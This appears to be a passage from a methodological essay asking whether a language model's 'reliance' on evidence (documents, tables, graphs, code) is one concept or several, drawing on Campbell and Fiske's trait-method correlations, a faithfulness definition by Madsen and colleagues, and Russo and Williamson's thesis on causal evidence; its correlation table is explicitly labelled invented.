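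Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods and comparing all the correlations. They found that the method often affected the correlations more than the trait did. In one study of animals, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87 when the experimenter measured both with an activity wheel. Hunger measured with the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger measured in an obstruction box. Someone who saw only the wheel's results might have thought hunger and thirst were nearly the same thing.

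They also describe a test of social intelligence that failed because it didn't measure anything distinct. Three of its parts correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with each other, but at 0.29 to 0.48 with parts of a test of mental alertness.

The same comparison could work for reliance. Suppose testers give many models a set of facts as documents and as tables, and run removal and substitution tests on both. They also score how often each model's citations support its answers. The following correlations across models are all invented:

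| What the scores reflect | Different tests, same evidence type | Same test, different types | Different tests and types | Reliance test and support score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One general tendency to rely on evidence | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| A separate tendency for each evidence type | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Something different for each test | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Several related tendencies | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
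| Mostly general ability | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The top row would be evidence for one concept, and the row with "something different for each test" would be evidence for separate ones. Testers need the support score to recognise the case in the bottom row, where scores on all the reliance tests correlate with one another but almost as strongly with support, perhaps because stronger models do better at everything.

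The second row would show that models that rely on documents don't necessarily rely on tables, but "reliance" could still mean the same thing for both. To find out whether it does, testers should also compare individual answers and check whether removal and substitution are related in the same way for documents as for tables.

Correlations alone can't show whether reliance is one concept or several, because someone has to decide what counts as a trait and what counts as a method. Campbell and Fiske rearranged the social intelligence data so that memory, comprehension and vocabulary became the traits, and social or abstract content became the method. Comprehension and vocabulary then showed some validity, though the data were the same. Similarly, a table is a method in a study of reliance in general, but part of the trait in a study of reliance on tables.

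*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts Campbell and Fiske's approach to 56 AI benchmarks, checking whether benchmarks for the same concept rank models more similarly than benchmarks for different concepts. Work on faithfulness has filled in only small parts of such a table. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), a study of chains of thought, scores each intervention in three ways and reports correlations of at least 0.67 between the scores. Because all three scores come from the same intervention, this is closer to what Campbell and Fiske call reliability, meaning agreement between very similar methods. The study also found that the pattern of faithfulness across languages and tasks in one model correlated with the pattern in another at only 0.10 to 0.52, so a table filled in for one model might not hold for another.

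Less similar measures can disagree often. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) compared two measures of whether a model's explanations are faithful. On ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, they disagreed on 48% of the explanations on average across four models, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses. This seems to count against a single concept, but it isn't conclusive. As Cronbach and Meehl note, when two tests fail to correlate as expected, the problem could be with either test or with the concept.

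### A definition with blanks to fill

Madsen and colleagues define faithfulness in a way that could cover every evidence type. Their definition applies to an attribution, which is a set of scores for how much each part of the input mattered. An attribution is faithful only relative to a particular model, a set of interventions and a tolerance, and it has to meet two conditions:

1. Agreement: the scores predict the effect of each intervention to within the tolerance.
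2. Validity: the model's training has prepared it for the altered inputs.

They write agreement as

$$|\Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta}\ell_y| \le \xi$$

where $\Delta \ell_y$ is the observed change in the model's raw score for output $y$, $\hat{\Delta}\ell_y$ is the change that the attribution predicts, and $\xi$ is the tolerance.

The earlier case of two passages that each state the answer shows how much depends on the blanks. Here the effect is the drop in the success rate, and the prediction for removing both passages is the sum of their scores:

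| Passages removed | Observed drop | Predicted by removal scores (0 and 0) | Predicted by Shapley values (½ and ½) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either one | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With a tolerance of 0.1, the removal scores meet the agreement condition if the interventions remove one passage at a time, but not if they include removing both. The Shapley values meet it only if removing both is the sole intervention. With a tolerance of 0.5, the Shapley values meet it for all the removals.

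The validity condition addresses the worry that altered evidence looks damaged. Steerling-8B was trained to fill in hidden tokens, so it has processed many blanks, but that training doesn't prepare it for false dates or extra rows. A blank can also differ from a deletion. If a blank replaces the lorry's cost, the table visibly lacks a number, but if the whole row is deleted, the table looks complete and adds up to 40.

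The argument for treating reliance as one concept is that its definition stays the same whether the unit of evidence is a passage, a table cell, a graph edge or a code statement. In each case, a tester checks whether the scores predict what happens. Similarly, speed is one concept even though a passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the ground.

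But testers have no rule for converting the results of one intervention into those of another, as physicists do for the two speeds. A list of the rows that matter can perfectly predict the effect of every deletion without predicting the effect of changing a cost. On this view, reliance is many concepts, and the definition gives them a common template.

This objection seems right about interventions but not about evidence types. Testers can delete, replace and add items in documents, tables, graphs and programs, but deletion and replacement can give opposite results within a single table. If the definition does divide reliance into several concepts, it divides it more by kind of edit than by type of evidence. Anyone reporting that an answer "relied on row 3" should therefore name the edits used to test this.

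### Two kinds of evidence for one cause

In a related dispute in medicine, Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed in 2007 that, to establish a causal claim, researchers normally need to show both that the supposed cause and effect are correlated after allowing for other factors and that some mechanism explains the correlation. Williamson's *Establishing causal claims in medicine* (2019) illustrates this with a review of mobile phones by the International Agency for Research on Cancer. Two large studies had found a correlation between heavy use and certain cancers, but the evidence for a mechanism was weak. The agency therefore considered chance or bias the most likely explanation and did not regard causation as established.

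The thesis is controversial because evidence-based medicine ranks clinical studies far above other sources of evidence about mechanisms. Part of the dispute may be verbal. Illari (2011), in *Mechanistic evidence*, points out that "mechanistic evidence" can mean either a type of evidence or any evidence about a mechanism. Williamson counts clinical trials as a possible source of evidence about mechanisms.

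Removal and substitution tests for reliance resemble evidence of correlation, while query logs and studies of a model's internals resemble evidence of mechanisms. Needing both kinds of evidence doesn't imply that there are two concepts of reliance, since in the causal case both help to establish one claim, that A causes B. Williamson stresses that the thesis is about how to establish causes, not what causation is.

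However, the comparison with medicine fails partly because a tester can run the same model with and without a row, which rules out many of the other factors that could explain a correlation in medicine. Medical researchers need mechanisms partly because they can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it under identical conditions.

The other difference is that Williamson requires only that a mechanism exists, not that researchers know its details. That requirement is informative for mobile phones and cancer, because there may be no mechanism linking them. But a language model is built so that any token in its input can influence its answer, so the existence of a route shows almost nothing. Reliance depends on whether the model used the token's content, and researchers can't determine that without the details of the route.

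Williamson says "normally" because of two exceptions, and both have counterparts here. One is overdetermination, where another cause would have produced the effect anyway, as happens with redundant evidence. A tester can often remove the second cause and test the first, as with two redundant passages, but Williamson gives an example where this is impossible. An unstable atom can reach its ground state through either of two intermediate states, but it can't be in both. It may be equally likely to reach the ground state from each, and nobody can rule out one state while varying the other.

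Redundancy is also the best argument for more than one concept. When two passages each contain the answer, one reader may stop after passage 1 and another after passage 2, though both would succeed with either passage alone. These readers are alike if "relied on" refers to what the answer depended on, but they differ if it refers to which passage actually produced the answer. People could therefore know everything about both readers and still disagree about whether the first relied on passage 2, because they meant different things. The same ambiguity arises with two table rows or two graph paths, so it gives no reason to define reliance separately for each evidence type.

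### Rows and edges that aren't there

Williamson's other exception is for causes that are absences. If a failure to treat a patient causes a blood clot, no mechanism can start from the treatment, because it never happened. Likewise, the depot total depends on the table having no other North repairs, but a row that doesn't exist can't pass information to the model.

An insertion test can detect this dependence in the same way for a table and a document. A complete-looking ledger is better evidence that there were no other repairs than two separate sentences are, but this difference in support doesn't require another kind of reliance.

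Citation is harder because a model can cite the cells containing 40 and 60, but it can't cite repairs that aren't in the table. It would have to cite the whole table or a search of it. Even an insertion test covers only the rows the tester thinks of adding. For example, a model that stops reading after the lorry's row would detect a new repair placed above that row but miss one placed below it.

When a graph is missing an edge, testers may also disagree about the right answer. After a tester deletes the edge from North to its lorry, one test may accept only 40 and another only "insufficient information". The tests differ because their designers make different assumptions about whether the graph is complete, even though they seem to use different concepts of reliance.

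A yes-or-no question doesn't even have a total that could helpfully change. Suppose the question is whether North and South share a vehicle, and the graph contains no edge connecting South to North's van or lorry. The answer "no" relies on the absence of many edges, and adding any one of them should change it to "yes", so it is misleading to say that the answer relies on a particular piece of the graph. This slightly favours the family view, since "the answer relies on this sentence" and "the answer relies on there being no such edge" need different citations and tests. Still, both claims imply that changing the relevant fact would change the answer.

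### Code that contradicts its own name

If `north_repairs` mistakenly contains the condition `kind != "repair"`, a reader who goes by the function's name reports 100 and an agent that runs it reports 30. Both could cite the function. Relying on code as text and relying on code as behaviour may therefore seem to be separate concepts.

A reader who relies on a function's name and an agent that relies on its output are better understood as relying on separate pieces of evidence. Citing only "the function" hides this difference, just as citing a whole table hides which rows someone added up.

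Timing complicates this. If a tester corrects the condition after the agent has run the function and doesn't let the agent rerun it, the agent will still report 30. If the tester leaves the code alone and changes the output from 30 to 31, the agent should report 31. The first test suggests that the answer didn't rely on the code, and the second shows that it relied on the code's output. These results don't conflict, because the code affected the answer only through its output.
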